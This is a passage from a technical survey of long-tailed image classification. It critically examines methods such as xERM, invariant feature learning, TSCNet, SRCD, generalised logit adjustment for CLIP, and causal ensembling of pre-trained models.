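xERM's gain also seems to come partly from better features, which suggests a cause other than class frequencies, since a change of prior requires only a new offset. In the xERM tests of frozen backbones on the full ImageNet, the xERM backbone based on logit adjustment reached 60.2%, against 56.5% for the plain one. On CIFAR-100-LT, applying xERM only to the classifier, on a plain backbone, gave 45.9%, barely above the 45.5% of logit adjustment itself, while training the whole network with xERM gave 46.9%. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation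 Model under Long-tailed Distribution* likewise reports that logit adjustment mostly balances the classifier and does little for the representation of tail classes.

The better features may come from the softer labels or simply from more training, since xERM trains the original network and then a new one. On ImageNet-LT, xERM starting from logit adjustment reached 53.2% accuracy after two rounds of 90 epochs, close to the 52.8% that Hong and colleagues reported for logit adjustment alone after 180 epochs.

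S would matter in its own right if images of the same class also looked different in the two domains, as in the earlier example of the city and the mountains.

### Uneven attributes within a class

Tang, Tao and colleagues take up this possibility. They call their problem generalised long-tailed classification: the images within a class are also long-tailed, because some colours, poses and backgrounds are common and others rare. They describe an image by class-specific components z_c, such as the presence of feathers or wheels, and attributes z_a, which cover everything else that varies within a class. Bayes' rule then gives

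P(y | z_c, z_a) = [P(z_c | y) / P(z_c)] · [P(z_a | y, z_c) / P(z_a | z_c)] · P(y)

The last factor is the class bias, which logit adjustment removes. The middle factor is the attribute bias, which exceeds one when an attribute is more common in class y than among all images with the same components. In one of the paper's examples, a harvester, which is a tail class, is photographed in a field. Tractors are a head class and usually stand in fields too, so the field raises the probability of "tractor".

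The formula is exact. Tang, Tao and colleagues assume only that P(z_c | y) stays fixed and let the attributes change, whereas label shift assumes that all of P(x | y) stays fixed.

A case with equal class counts isolates the attribute bias. Suppose a dataset has 500 photographs of snowmobiles and 500 of quad bikes. Snow appears in 95% of the snowmobile pictures and 5% of the quad bike pictures, and within each class the background is independent of the vehicle's visible shape. A new picture shows a vehicle on snow whose shape is four times more typical of a quad bike. The odds of a quad bike against a snowmobile are

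(4 / 1) × (0.05 / 0.95) = 4 / 19

so a perfect classifier for this population gives "quad bike" a probability of 17%. If both vehicles appear on snow equally often at test, the right answer is 80%.

With equal counts, logit adjustment changes nothing. No other fixed offset would work either, because pictures on snow need a correction of ln 19 = 2.94 in favour of the quad bike, and pictures without snow need the same correction in favour of the snowmobile. The correction would have to depend on whether the picture contains snow, or the classifier would have to learn to ignore snow.

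As with the cow on grass, the training association is useful if it persists in new data. The decomposition also contains no do-operator. Calling an attribute a confounder requires a further causal assumption, for example that the photographer's choice of location influences both the background and the kind of vehicle in the picture.

### Benchmarks that separate the two kinds of imbalance

To measure the two biases separately, Tang, Tao and colleagues built ImageNet-GLT and MSCOCO-GLT, each with three protocols:

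- In the class-wise protocol, the training set is long-tailed and the test set has equal classes, with the same mix of attributes as in training.
- In the attribute-wise protocol, the training set has equal classes, and the test set evens out the attributes as well.
- In the generalised protocol, the training set is long-tailed and the test set evens out both classes and attributes.

MSCOCO-GLT contains objects cropped from larger photographs, sorted into 29 classes and labelled by people for 196 attributes. Researchers may use these labels to build the test set but not to train models. ImageNet has no attribute labels, so Tang, Tao and colleagues passed its images through a pre-trained ResNet-50, divided each class into six clusters of similar features, and treated the clusters as attributes. They made the two largest clusters 70% of each class, the middle two 20% and the smallest two 10%.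 The balanced test set has ten images from each cluster.

The attributes are observed in MSCOCO-GLT and estimated in ImageNet-GLT. A cluster can reflect a material or a background, but it may also reflect differences in the object itself.

When every ImageNet-GLT class had 114 training images, a plain classifier correctly labelled 57.0% of test images from the common clusters, 40.1% from the middle ones and 28.1% from the rare ones. Accuracy therefore differed widely within classes even though the classes were the same size. Some of this gap may still be due to a shortage of training images, because a typical class has about 80 in its two largest clusters and 11 in its two smallest.

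Corrections for class frequency did not close the gap. In the attribute-wise protocol, classifier re-training scored 41.6% overall and Balanced Softmax 41.3%, compared with 41.7% for the plain softmax. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Causal Logit Perturbation* (2025) later found the same weakness in rebalancing methods on both benchmarks.

Cao and colleagues' adaptive margin is an exception, raising attribute-wise accuracy on MSCOCO-GLT from 50.2% to 55.5%. With equal class counts, its margins are the same for every class, so the gain cannot come from rebalancing. It may come from the margin itself or from the different learning-rate schedule that Tang, Tao and colleagues used for this method.

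### Invariant feature learning

Their own remedy, invariant feature learning, tries to make the features of a class independent of its attributes. Because the training data have no attribute labels, it uses the network's confidence as a substitute. Within a class, Tang, Tao and colleagues treat the first and last factors of the decomposition as constant, so low confidence in the true class should indicate rare attributes. The procedure is:

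1. Train with ordinary cross-entropy for 60 epochs.
2. Build two versions of the training data, called environments. The first samples the images of each class uniformly. The second increases the share of the least confident 20% of each class to 80%.
3. Train on both environments, adding to the cross-entropy a small multiple of ‖f(x) − C_y‖, the distance between an image's features and the mean features of its class across both environments.
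4. Rebuild the environments every 20 epochs.

If the features depend on the background, the class mean will move when the mix of backgrounds changes. Pulling images from both environments towards one mean should discourage this dependence.

These are the accuracies on ImageNet-GLT in per cent. RandAugment is a standard augmentation method that applies random distortions to the training images.

| Training | Class-wise | Attribute-wise | Generalised |
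|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 42.52 | 41.73 | 34.75 |
| Distance penalty, one environment | 39.74 | 39.99 | 32.82 |
| Invariant feature learning, two environments | 45.97 | 45.89 | 37.96 |
| Invariant feature learning, three environments | 46.06 | 45.95 | 38.32 |
| RandAugment | 46.40 | 46.29 | 38.24 |
| RandAugment with invariant feature learning | 53.40 | 52.14 | 44.90 |

The comparison of one and two environments is a good ablation. With one environment, the distance penalty causes a loss of about two points, and adding the second changes this to a gain of more than three. Combining the method with logit adjustment raised accuracy in the generalised protocol from 37.8% to 40.5%, so the two corrections complement each other.

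It is less clear that the gain comes from invariance. The two environments share one class mean and their losses are added, so training on them is equivalent to training on a single dataset in which each low-confidence image counts about four times as much as the others. Training on this dataset without the distance penalty would separate the effect of the sampling from that of the penalty, but Tang, Tao and colleagues do not report this control. They did try focal loss, which also emphasises difficult images, and it lowered accuracy in all three protocols, so not every form of this emphasis is enough to produce the gain.

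The results by cluster are also hard to reconcile with the intended mechanism, because rare clusters should have gained most if the network had stopped relying on common attributes. In the attribute-wise protocol, the method raised accuracy by 4.4 points on common clusters, 4.7 on middle ones and 3.4 on rare ones, so the gap between common and rare clusters grew slightly, from 28.8 to 29.9 points.

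Confidence is a rough estimate of attribute rarity, because a network may also be unsure when the object is blurred, small or similar to another class. Tang, Tao and colleagues support the estimate with a plot in which images closer to their class mean receive higher scores, but this shows only that unusual images are difficult. RandAugment, which does not identify attributes, does slightly better than their method in all three protocols. The large gain from using both suggests that they improve the features in different ways.

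Yang, Xu and colleagues (2023) continue this line of work in *Long-Tailed Classification Based on Coarse-Grained Leading Forest and Multi-center Loss*. Their multi-centre loss is meant to remove confusing attributes gradually while the network learns its features.

### Backgrounds as a confounder in vision transformers

*Empowering Vision Transformers with Multi-Scale Causal Intervention for Long-Tailed Image Classification* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes both kinds of confounder in one causal graph. One is the class distribution, which is either balanced or imbalanced, as in xERM. The other is "semantic" and consists mainly of the background. Each confounder has arrows to the image and the prediction. The proposed method, TSCNet, has a separate stage for each confounder.

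The first stage deals with backgrounds:

1. An object detector, or a map of the regions that influence a classifier, locates the main object in each training image. The method masks the object and stores what remains in a dictionary of backgrounds.
2. A vision transformer processes an image as a sequence of small patches. During training, the method picks a random background from the dictionary and adds some of its patches to the sequence.
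3. The method also groups the backgrounds into clusters and adds a weighted sum of the cluster averages to the image's features.

The second stage fine-tunes the network on a class-balanced dataset. To avoid repeating the same few tail images, it blends each image's amplitude spectrum with that of another image. This changes colours and textures but mostly preserves shapes. The blending becomes stronger for classes the network handles well and weaker for the rest.

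Accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 100, in per cent, was:

| Method | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40.4 | 79.5 |
| Head-direction subtraction | 45.0 | 80.3 |
| xERM | 45.5 | 79.9 |
| TSCNet | 47.2 | 86.0 |

The two older causal methods gain about five points on the ResNet and less than one on the transformer. Yan and colleagues attribute this difference to the transformer's finer-grained features, which they think make spurious associations harder to model. But without these methods, the transformer already scores almost 40 points higher than the ResNet, despite training for 40 epochs rather than 200. This is almost certainly because it was pre-trained on other images. The table therefore does not separate the effect of architecture from that of pre-training, which can introduce its own bias.

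The background confounder is estimated, since the dictionary depends on how well the detector or map finds the object. The adjustment is also approximate. Each image keeps its own background patches, so a network can still associate snow with snowmobiles. The feature-level step also weights each cluster according to the image, whereas backdoor adjustment averages over the overall distribution of backgrounds.

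In an ablation at an imbalance ratio of 50, the background stage raised overall accuracy from 81.7% to 84.5% and tail accuracy from 71.2% to 74.8%. The balanced stage, which equalises the class counts, then raised them to 87.7% and 81.9%, so it accounted for two thirds of the improvement on tail classes. Yan and colleagues do not compare this stage with plain logit adjustment on the same network.

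Yan and colleagues also tested whether the contents of the background dictionary matter. With only the feature-level step, accuracy was 82.8% with real backgrounds, 82.1% with random features, 82.0% with average image features and 81.6% with zeros. This is the right kind of control, but real backgrounds beat random features by only 0.7 points, and tail accuracy was almost the same as without any intervention. The 0.7-point difference is hard to interpret because they report both 82.0% and 82.6% on VireoFood-172, a set of food photographs, for what appears to be the same configuration. The patch-level step helped more, adding 2.2 points on its own, but they did not run a similar control for it. Extra patches from random photographs might also help, as ordinary data augmentation.

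### Do tail classes attract more shortcuts?

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the object, such as the sea behind a boat. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* argues that tail classes are especially prone to shortcuts because their few images tend to share a context. Suppose 80% of all speedboat photographs show open sea. The chance that five randomly chosen photographs all show it is 0.8⁵, or 33%. With 500 photographs the chance is practically zero, so the training set includes some speedboats in other settings and the network has to learn what the boat looks like.

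This mechanism does not require a difference between the training and test distributions, and the paper explicitly assumes that P(x | y) is the same in both. The association arises by chance because the sample is small, whereas the attribute bias that Tang, Tao and colleagues describe would remain with any number of images.

The evidence comes from class activation maps, or CAMs, which indicate where in an image the support for a class lies. Before the last layer, a convolutional network has a grid of feature vectors A(u), one for each location u. The map for class c is

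M_c(u) = max(0, w_c · A(u))

scaled so that its values add up to one. In a network that averages A(u) over all locations to obtain its features, the score of class c is the average of w_c · A(u), plus any offset. The map therefore displays the positive contributions to the score.

The diagnosis compares two networks, one trained on the full, balanced CIFAR-100 and the other on CIFAR-100-LT. Each network produces a map for the same image and its true class, and the two maps are compared by cosine similarity. They are very similar for head classes but substantially less so towards the tail. The paper interprets this drop as a shift of attention towards shortcuts, using the balanced network as the reference for correct attention.

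That interpretation is plausible, but there are others. Both networks learn from the same 500 images in the largest class. In the smallest class, at an imbalance ratio of 100, the balanced network still learns from 500 images while the other learns from only five. The maps would probably diverge there even if the network trained on five images made random errors and never used the background. The paper acknowledges that class confusion and optimisation noise can also lower the similarity, and that the balanced network's map is not a ground truth.

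For each tail image, the paper also computes the map for the head class to which the long-tailed network assigns the highest probability. This map resembles the balanced network's map for the true class more closely than the long-tailed network's map for the tail class does. Both maps from the long-tailed network use the same feature vectors A(u) and differ only in the weight vector w_c, so the backbone must carry information about the relevant region that the tail class's weights do not use. This agrees with the earlier finding that a plain backbone contains more information about rare classes than its classifier uses.

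### Distilling activation maps from head to tail

The proposed method, SRCD, uses the head-class maps as teachers. It starts late in training, when the head classes have become reliable, and applies to classes with fewer than 100 training images:

1. For each tail image, find the three most probable head classes and compute their maps.
2. Average the three maps, giving more weight to those that are smooth and concentrated in a small area.
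3. Add a penalty for the squared difference between this average and the map of the true class. The penalty is proportional to 100 / n_y, so a class with five images gets a factor of 20.

In the paper's ImageNet-LT experiments, adding SRCD to five existing methods trained from scratch raised their overall accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points and their few-shot accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Adding it to LIFT, a method for fine-tuning a large pre-trained model, raised overall accuracy from 77.1% to 78.4% and few-shot accuracy from 72.8% to 75.2%. SRCD reduced accuracy in a few cases. One method lost 1.6 points on CIFAR-100-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10.

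SRCD treats the background as the shortcut but never identifies it during training. It assumes that smooth, compact maps lie on the object. An accompanying theorem proves that the penalty reduces attention to the background if the teacher map has less background attention than the tail map, but that condition needs evidence.

The paper provides some evidence from Pascal VOC 2012, whose object outlines make it possible to measure directly how much of the map falls inside the object. On a long-tailed selection of images, the share of total map values inside the object rose from about 46% with LIFT to 61% with SRCD (inside-to-outside ratios of 0.85 and 1.56). Accuracy rose from 78.4% to 83.2%. These figures confirm that SRCD moves attention towards objects, but because they combine all classes, they don't show that tail classes relied on backgrounds more than head classes did.

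The ablations support the use of head-class maps but do not fully explain why they help. On CIFAR-100-LT at a ratio of 100, SRCD raised few-shot accuracy from 31.9% to 35.5%, whereas replacing the teacher with a fixed mask at the centre of the image lowered it from 31.9% to 28.7%, so favouring the centre is not enough to produce the gain. The results also depend on how the three maps are weighted. On ImageNet-LT, SRCD raised one baseline's score from 54.7% to 56.0%, but the score was only 54.0% when the weights used smoothness alone and 53.6% when they used concentration alone.

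SRCD also raised few-shot accuracy on Places-LT by 0.6 to 3.0 points for four methods trained from scratch. The classes in Places-LT are scenes, so the "background" is often what the model must recognise, and suppressing it is unlikely to explain the gain. The head-class maps may instead give poorly trained tail classes a steadier signal about which parts of an image are informative.

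## Imbalance inherited from pre-trained models

The vision transformer in Yan and colleagues' comparison probably outperformed the ResNet mostly because it was pre-trained on other images. Much recent work on long-tailed data also starts with a pre-trained network, usually CLIP, which was trained on a far larger collection, and fine-tunes it by continuing its training on the long-tailed data. The pre-trained network has its own class bias, and the class counts of the long-tailed dataset contain no information about that bias. Researchers have tried both a statistical and a causal correction for it.

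### A second class distribution

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the web, so that an image's features match those of its own caption better than those of other captions. CLIP can then classify images without further training, which is called zero-shot classification. For each class y, the user writes a sentence such as "a photo of a cat", and its text features serve as the weight vector w_y. CLIP predicts the class whose text features are most similar to the image's features.

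Some things appear on the web far more often than others, so a zero-shot classifier trained on web data may favour common classes for the same reason a plain softmax classifier does. But OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, and captions are not class labels, so nobody can look up the class prior directly.

*Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) estimates CLIP's class prior from the model's behaviour and sorts the ImageNet classes by it. Zero-shot accuracy was 78.0% on the third of classes with the highest estimated prior and 57.2% on the third with the lowest. After fine-tuning on the full ImageNet, the figures were 83.6% and 77.3%. ImageNet is roughly balanced, so its class counts cannot explain the remaining 6.3-point gap.

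### Estimating the hidden prior and subtracting it

Generalised logit adjustment removes a class prior from each of two models and adds the results. Let f_y(x) be the fine-tuned model's score for class y, z_y(x) the zero-shot model's score, π_y the class's share of the fine-tuning data and q_y its share of the pre-training data. The method predicts the class with the largest

f_y(x) − log π_y + z_y(x) − log q_y

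The derivation applies Bayes' rule twice. Under label shift, subtracting log π_y from the fine-tuned model's scores ranks the classes by how likely that model's output is given each class. Subtracting log q_y from the zero-shot model's scores does the same for its output. If the two outputs are independent given the class, their likelihoods multiply, so their log-likelihoods add.

In the earlier two-class example, the corrected odds for the image were 3 to 1 in favour of the tail class. Suppose the zero-shot model gives odds of 6 to 1 for the head class, which was four times as common in pre-training. Dividing by four leaves 1.5 to 1 for the head. Together the two models then favour the tail by 2 to 1, whereas without the correction for pre-training they would favour the head by 2 to 1.

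Since q is unknown, the original method fits it to labelled images from a balanced validation set:

1. Start with the same q_y for every class.
2. Compute the cross-entropy of the adjusted scores z_y(x) − log q_y on the labelled images.
3. Change q by gradient descent to lower this loss, keeping every q_y non-negative and their sum equal to one.
4. Repeat for 2,000 steps.

This works in theory because, under label shift, subtracting the true log prior from the zero-shot scores gives the lowest balanced error that any function of those scores can achieve.

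An extended version of the paper adds a faster estimate. It averages the zero-shot probabilities over the labelled images of each class and looks for the prior that these averages reproduce. Suppose images of class A receive an average probability of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, while images of class B receive 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The prior then has to satisfy

q_A = 0.9 q_A + 0.4 q_B

which gives q_A = 0.8. The estimate is 4 to 1 because the model gives A too much probability on images of B four times as strongly as the reverse.

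The arithmetic would be the same if B were as common as A on the web but had a misleading name. So q measures lopsided confusion between classes, and Zhu, Cui and colleagues can interpret it as a frequency because they assume label shift. They tested the original method on a network trained on CIFAR-10-LT at an imbalance ratio of 10, where the prior is known and label shift holds by construction, and recovered the prior almost exactly.

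It is much less likely to hold between the web and a benchmark. Zhu, Cui and colleagues point out that dogs and cats could be equally common in the pre-training data overall, with dogs more common among the sketches. They tested OpenCLIP, a CLIP model trained on the public web collection LAION, on 400 sketches of eight kinds of animal. Subtracting a prior estimated from sketches raised accuracy from 92.25% to 93.00%, or three more correct images. Subtracting a prior estimated from LAION's own images lowered it to 89.50%. The useful offset is therefore the model's bias on the kind of image it will classify, even if that differs from the overall class frequencies.

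The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the fine-tuned model starts from the zero-shot model's weights. If both models rely on the same evidence, adding their scores counts it twice. Still, Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that weighting the two models' scores equally worked best on ImageNet, as their theory predicts.

### What the subtraction adds

On the full ImageNet, generalised logit adjustment raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned CLIP from 81.3% to 82.8%, and from 77.3% to 78.8% on the third of classes with the lowest estimated prior. The long-tailed results below are percentages for a fully fine-tuned CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned networks and does not correct for the pre-training prior.

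| Method | ImageNet-LT, few-shot | ImageNet-LT, all | Places-LT, few-shot | Places-LT, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.2 | 60.8 | 12.5 | 31.3 |
| Post-hoc logit adjustment | 56.9 | 64.9 | 34.0 | 39.3 |
| Balanced Softmax | 56.8 | 65.1 | 39.5 | 44.3 |
| WiSE-FT | 61.1 | 66.7 | 43.9 | 44.7 |
| Generalised logit adjustment | 63.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 46.1 |

The last row differs from ordinary logit adjustment by adding the zero-shot predictions and correcting them. WiSE-FT makes only the first change, in a different form, and achieves more than half of the gain on ImageNet-LT and most of it on Places-LT. A cleaner comparison would add the zero-shot scores with and without log q_y, but the long-tailed results do not include this comparison.

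The subtraction does help the zero-shot model by itself. With 16 labelled images per class, it improved CLIP on all 11 datasets that Zhu, Cui and colleagues tried, by 1.6 points on average.

They also argue that models trained on the same data should share a prior. An estimate of this prior from a small CLIP raised that model's ImageNet accuracy by 2.0 points and the accuracy of two larger CLIPs by 0.5 and 0.7 points. Some of the bias therefore carries over. The larger models may have gained less because the rest of the bias is specific to the small network, or because they are less biased.

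### Why changing fewer weights helps rare classes

The choice of fine-tuning method for CLIP can matter as much as the choice of offset to subtract. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* that heavy fine-tuning, which updates a large share of the weights, can hurt performance on tail classes. Their method, LIFT, trains only a small number of weights.

An extended version, *LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025), reports that fine-tuning all of CLIP with the logit-adjusted loss gave 71.6% accuracy on ImageNet-LT, while freezing the backbone and training only a classifier gave 73.6%. On Places-LT the figures were 46.6% and 48.4%. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy on the head classes but lowered it by more on the tail classes.

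To find out why, Shi, Wei and Li measured how similar each image's features are to the average features of its class. After full fine-tuning, the distribution of this similarity differed clearly between the training and test images of tail classes. Because these classes have so few training images, the backbone has fitted to those particular images, and label shift fails for the features even though it holds for the photographs. The logit-adjusted loss no longer makes the right correction, because it assumes that P(h | y), the distribution of features within a class, is the same in training and test.

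Training between 0.1% and 2% of the weights largely avoided the problem, even when those weights were chosen arbitrarily. The full LIFT+ method trains small added modules and a cosine classifier that starts from CLIP's text features. It uses the ordinary logit-adjusted loss and reached 77.0% on ImageNet-LT in five epochs.

The advantage of light fine-tuning depends on how many classes are rare. *LT-Soups* (Aminbeidokhti, Roy and colleagues, 2025) created 33 subsampled versions of CIFAR-100, varying the imbalance ratio and the number of head classes. On average, light fine-tuning scored higher than full fine-tuning on tail classes (76.4% against 70.2%) but lower on head classes (84.3% against 87.0%).

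Two 2026 papers also attribute damage in the pre-trained model to fine-tuning. *CUE* reports that fine-tuning on long-tailed data often increases confusion between related classes, and attributes this to training with a single label per image. *Fine-Tuning Impairs the Balancedness of Foundation Models in Long-tailed Personalized Federated Learning* finds that fine-tuning can reduce accuracy below the zero-shot level by eroding the model's "inherent class balance".

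### Data imbalance and parameter imbalance

CLIP can have "inherent class balance" and still have a class bias of its own. *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that zero-shot CLIP scores 67.9% on the many-shot classes of ImageNet-LT and 66.0% on the few-shot classes. CLIP is nearly balanced with respect to ImageNet-LT's class counts because it was never trained on that dataset, but it can still be very uneven when the classes are grouped in another way.

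Chen and colleagues distinguish *data imbalance*, the unevenness in the fine-tuning data, from *parameter imbalance*, the unevenness that a model inherits from its pre-training data through its weights. They measure parameter imbalance as the ratio of the largest pre-training class prior to the smallest. Because the true prior is unavailable, they use the estimate q from generalised logit adjustment.

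They then split the classes of each benchmark into the usual many-, medium- and few-shot groups, and separately by q into the highest 30%, the next 30% and the remaining 40%. Combining the two splits gives nine groups. Classes that were rare in both respects had the lowest accuracy. Replacing plain cross-entropy with the logit-adjusted loss mostly removed the differences between many- and few-shot classes, but large differences remained between classes with high and low q. Many-shot classes with a low q did worse than with cross-entropy.

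The accuracies below, in per cent, are for a lightly fine-tuned CLIP after correction for the training prior:

| Dataset | Classes grouped by | Highest group | Middle group | Lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | training images | 79.7 | 76.2 | 73.3 |
| ImageNet-LT | estimated q | 88.1 | 77.9 | 65.3 |
| Places-LT | training images | 50.4 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| Places-LT | estimated q | 67.7 | 49.6 | 37.2 |

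Chen and colleagues conclude that parameter imbalance matters more than data imbalance. However, the comparison favours this conclusion because it groups classes once by their counts, which come from outside the model, and once by q, which comes from the model's mistakes. A class that CLIP predicts too readily gets a high q and usually a high recall, so recall will rise steeply with q whatever caused the mistakes.

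They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-LT and sorted its class accuracies by CLIP's q. The downward trend disappeared, which rules out the explanation that classes with a low q are simply hard. The trend therefore has something to do with CLIP.

A further experiment suggests that the interaction between the two imbalances is modest. Chen and colleagues thinned the Places data so that the classes with a high q had either the most training images or the fewest. Accuracy was 50.8% when they had the most and 51.2% when they had the fewest, compared with 53.6% for balanced training data. These are overall figures, so gains in some classes may hide losses in others.

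### Does CLIP's bias follow class frequency?

*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) counted how often each ImageNet class appeared in public web datasets by searching the captions for the class names. The counts were extremely uneven, and the same classes tended to be common or rare in every dataset. Yet a class's frequency correlated only weakly with CLIP's accuracy on it, much more weakly than for supervised classifiers. The correlation shrank further as the pre-training data grew.

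To find out why, Wen and colleagues trained CLIP models and ordinary classifiers from scratch on the same images, using a ResNet-50 for both. One reason they found is that CLIP compares each image only with the captions in the current batch, and a batch of 1,024 images covered only about 600 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Web data contains many more classes, so a batch covers a far smaller share of them. At each training step, CLIP therefore compares an image of a rare class with only some of the head classes.

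Training on a random subset of candidate classes at each step reproduced this effect in an ordinary classifier. Its predictions became much less biased towards the common classes, and subsets of about 100 classes worked best. More descriptive captions and more varied images within each class also made CLIP more robust.

Class frequency still affects how biased CLIP is. With the amount of data held constant, CLIP models trained on an extremely imbalanced dataset were more biased than models trained on a less imbalanced version. When the rare classes were cut to a single image each, a CLIP model trained from scratch on about 0.45 million images failed on those classes too.

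Large CLIP models are much more accurate on some classes than others, and class frequency in the training data explains little of the difference. Wen and colleagues suspect that some ImageNet classes are harder or ambiguous, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". They found that models trained on at least 400 million images mostly confuse a failing class with a few close neighbours. Their class counts are approximate because a caption may not name everything in an image, and this noise would weaken any correlation between frequency and accuracy.

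The estimates by Chen and colleagues are also hard to interpret as frequencies. MetaCLIP's training data was deliberately balanced across concepts, and Wen and colleagues found its ImageNet classes more balanced than those of other web datasets. But the estimated imbalance ratio on the Places-LT classes was 60 for MetaCLIP, 58 for CLIP and 63 for OpenCLIP. MetaCLIP's data may not be more balanced than the others for scene classes. If it is, much of q reflects something other than how often a class occurred.

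The origin of the bias matters less for the statistical correction than for its interpretation. An offset fitted to labelled images can reduce a bias towards "sunglasses" whether it comes from frequency or from an ambiguous name. However, the term "parameter imbalance" implies a particular origin, for which the evidence is incomplete.

### What happens when the correction moves into training

Ordinary logit adjustment often works at least as well inside the loss as after training, so Chen and colleagues tried the same with generalised logit adjustment. They added log π_y + log q_y to each logit in the training loss, fine-tuned the model, and then retrained the classifier. Test accuracy in per cent was:

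| Correction | ImageNet-LT, all | ImageNet-LT, lowest q | Places-LT, all | Places-LT, lowest q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prior only | 77.12 | 65.32 | 51.56 | 37.15 |
| Both priors, in the loss | 77.10 | 65.32 | 51.48 | 37.17 |
| Both priors, post hoc, with zero-shot scores | 77.42 | 65.30 | 51.98 | 35.87 |

Including log q_y in the loss had almost no effect. Chen and colleagues infer that parameter imbalance differs fundamentally from data imbalance and cannot be removed by adjusting logits.

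A simpler explanation for the failure is that the extra term corrects for a population that contributes no images to the loss. The loss depends on the fine-tuning images, whose class frequencies are π_y, and with τ = 1 the offset log π_y already accounts for these frequencies in full. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the extra term would make the fitted scores too low for every class with a high q. The network can also cancel a constant offset by changing its classifier. Because the second stage discards the classifier and retrains it, a correction that acts mainly there would probably be lost.

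The post-hoc row is stronger evidence against the statistical account. Generalised logit adjustment slightly improved overall accuracy, but it did not improve accuracy on the low-q classes of ImageNet-LT and lowered it on those of Places-LT, even though it should help these classes most. One likely reason is that adding the zero-shot scores brings in a much weaker model. Even after its own correction, zero-shot CLIP scored only 22.6% on the low-q classes of Places-LT.

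Chen and colleagues also tested whether the losses change the features. They discarded the classifier and labelled each test image by its nearest neighbours in a balanced validation set. Accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 71.25% with features from plain cross-entropy, 71.36% with the logit-adjusted loss and 71.26% with both priors in the loss. On the few-shot classes, it was 66.14%, 66.43% and 66.31%.

The features therefore hardly changed, which agrees with the earlier evidence that offsets mostly correct the classifier. So little change is also expected when fine-tuning leaves almost all the weights frozen. The test does not show that parameter imbalance lies in the features, because Chen and colleagues report its results only for groups based on training counts, not on q.

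### The incomplete semantic factor as a confounder

Chen and colleagues turn to a causal graph instead. Its central variable is the *incomplete semantic factor* C, the part of an object's appearance that a pre-trained model has learned to rely on. In their example, a fine-tuned OpenCLIP recognises a certain breed of dog mainly by its head, while a fine-tuned MetaCLIP uses the body. The graph has these arrows:

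- Parameter imbalance → C, because the pre-training data determine which parts a model has learned.
- C → X and U → X, because an image X combines the features captured by C with others, U, that the model cannot access.
- X → B → Y, where B is a representation corrected for data imbalance and Y is the prediction.
- C → Y, because a model's predictions depend on the parts it relies on.

This makes C a confounder with the backdoor path X ← C → Y. Each image has only one balanced representation b, so backdoor adjustment reduces to

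P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(y | b, c) P(c)

Since nobody can list every value of C, Chen and colleagues use three pre-trained models, CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP, to represent three values, each with a probability of one third. They fine-tune the models separately with the logit-adjusted loss, then average their predictions.

The graph uses C in two incompatible senses. If C is a property of a model, such as OpenCLIP's reliance on heads, it can influence the prediction but not the photograph, which exists before the model processes it. There is then no arrow C → X and no confounding. If C is a property of the photograph, such as whether the head is visible, then C → X is reasonable. But a model's pre-training does not determine which part of the dog the photograph shows, and all three models receive the same photograph, so averaging over them does not average over C.

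The experiment meant to show that C is a confounder has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues generated pictures of six classes, including dogs and aeroplanes, each showing either the front or the rest of the object. They trained one ResNet-32 on equal numbers of both and another on 90 pictures of fronts and 10 of the rest per class. The second network did worse on a balanced test set. But the mix was the same in every class, so the visible part carried no information about the label and could not create a spurious correlation with it. The result shows that a network learns little from ten pictures. This is the within-class imbalance described in the previous section, and the experiment did not use a pre-trained classifier.

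### Is the adjustment more than an ensemble?

Averaging the predictions of several models with equal weights is one of the oldest ways to raise accuracy. It works whenever the models make partly different mistakes, with no need for a confounder. On ImageNet-LT the average of the three models reached 79.6% overall, compared with 77.0% for LIFT. The results by group, in per cent, were:

| Models averaged | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot |
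|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.25 | 76.05 | 71.53 |
| OpenCLIP | 79.94 | 76.17 | 71.70 |
| MetaCLIP | 80.45 | 77.06 | 72.64 |
| CLIP and OpenCLIP | 81.65 | 77.99 | 73.91 |
| CLIP and MetaCLIP | 81.86 | 78.26 | 74.33 |
| OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP | 81.64 | 78.02 | 74.08 |
| All three | 82.21 | 78.75 | 74.99 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the few-shot classes gain most, but these classes also have the most errors to remove. The three-model average makes 10% fewer errors than CLIP alone on many-shot classes, 11% fewer on medium-shot and 12% fewer on few-shot, a nearly uniform reduction. On iNaturalist 2018 the order is reversed, with many-shot accuracy rising 9.9 points over LIFT and few-shot accuracy only 1.3.

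The method is meant to reduce parameter imbalance, so classes with a low q should benefit more than the rest. On Places-LT, these classes gained 1.3 to 1.5 points over the logit-adjusted model. Overall accuracy rose by about 1.5 points, so there is no sign that the gap between low-q classes and the rest narrowed.

The gains also shrink with each added model, as they would in an ordinary ensemble. Weighting the groups by their number of classes gives an overall accuracy of about 77.3% for the average single model, 78.9% for the average pair and 79.6% for all three. If averaging M models divides the removable part of their error by M, the second model should help three times as much as the third. Here the second adds 1.7 points and the third adds 0.6. Ordinary ensembling can therefore explain this pattern without the causal explanation, though the pattern does not rule that explanation out.

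A direct test would compare three kinds of ensemble:

- three fine-tunings of the same CLIP, with different random seeds;
- three CLIPs pre-trained separately on the same data, each fine-tuned once;
- three CLIPs pre-trained on different data, as in the published method.

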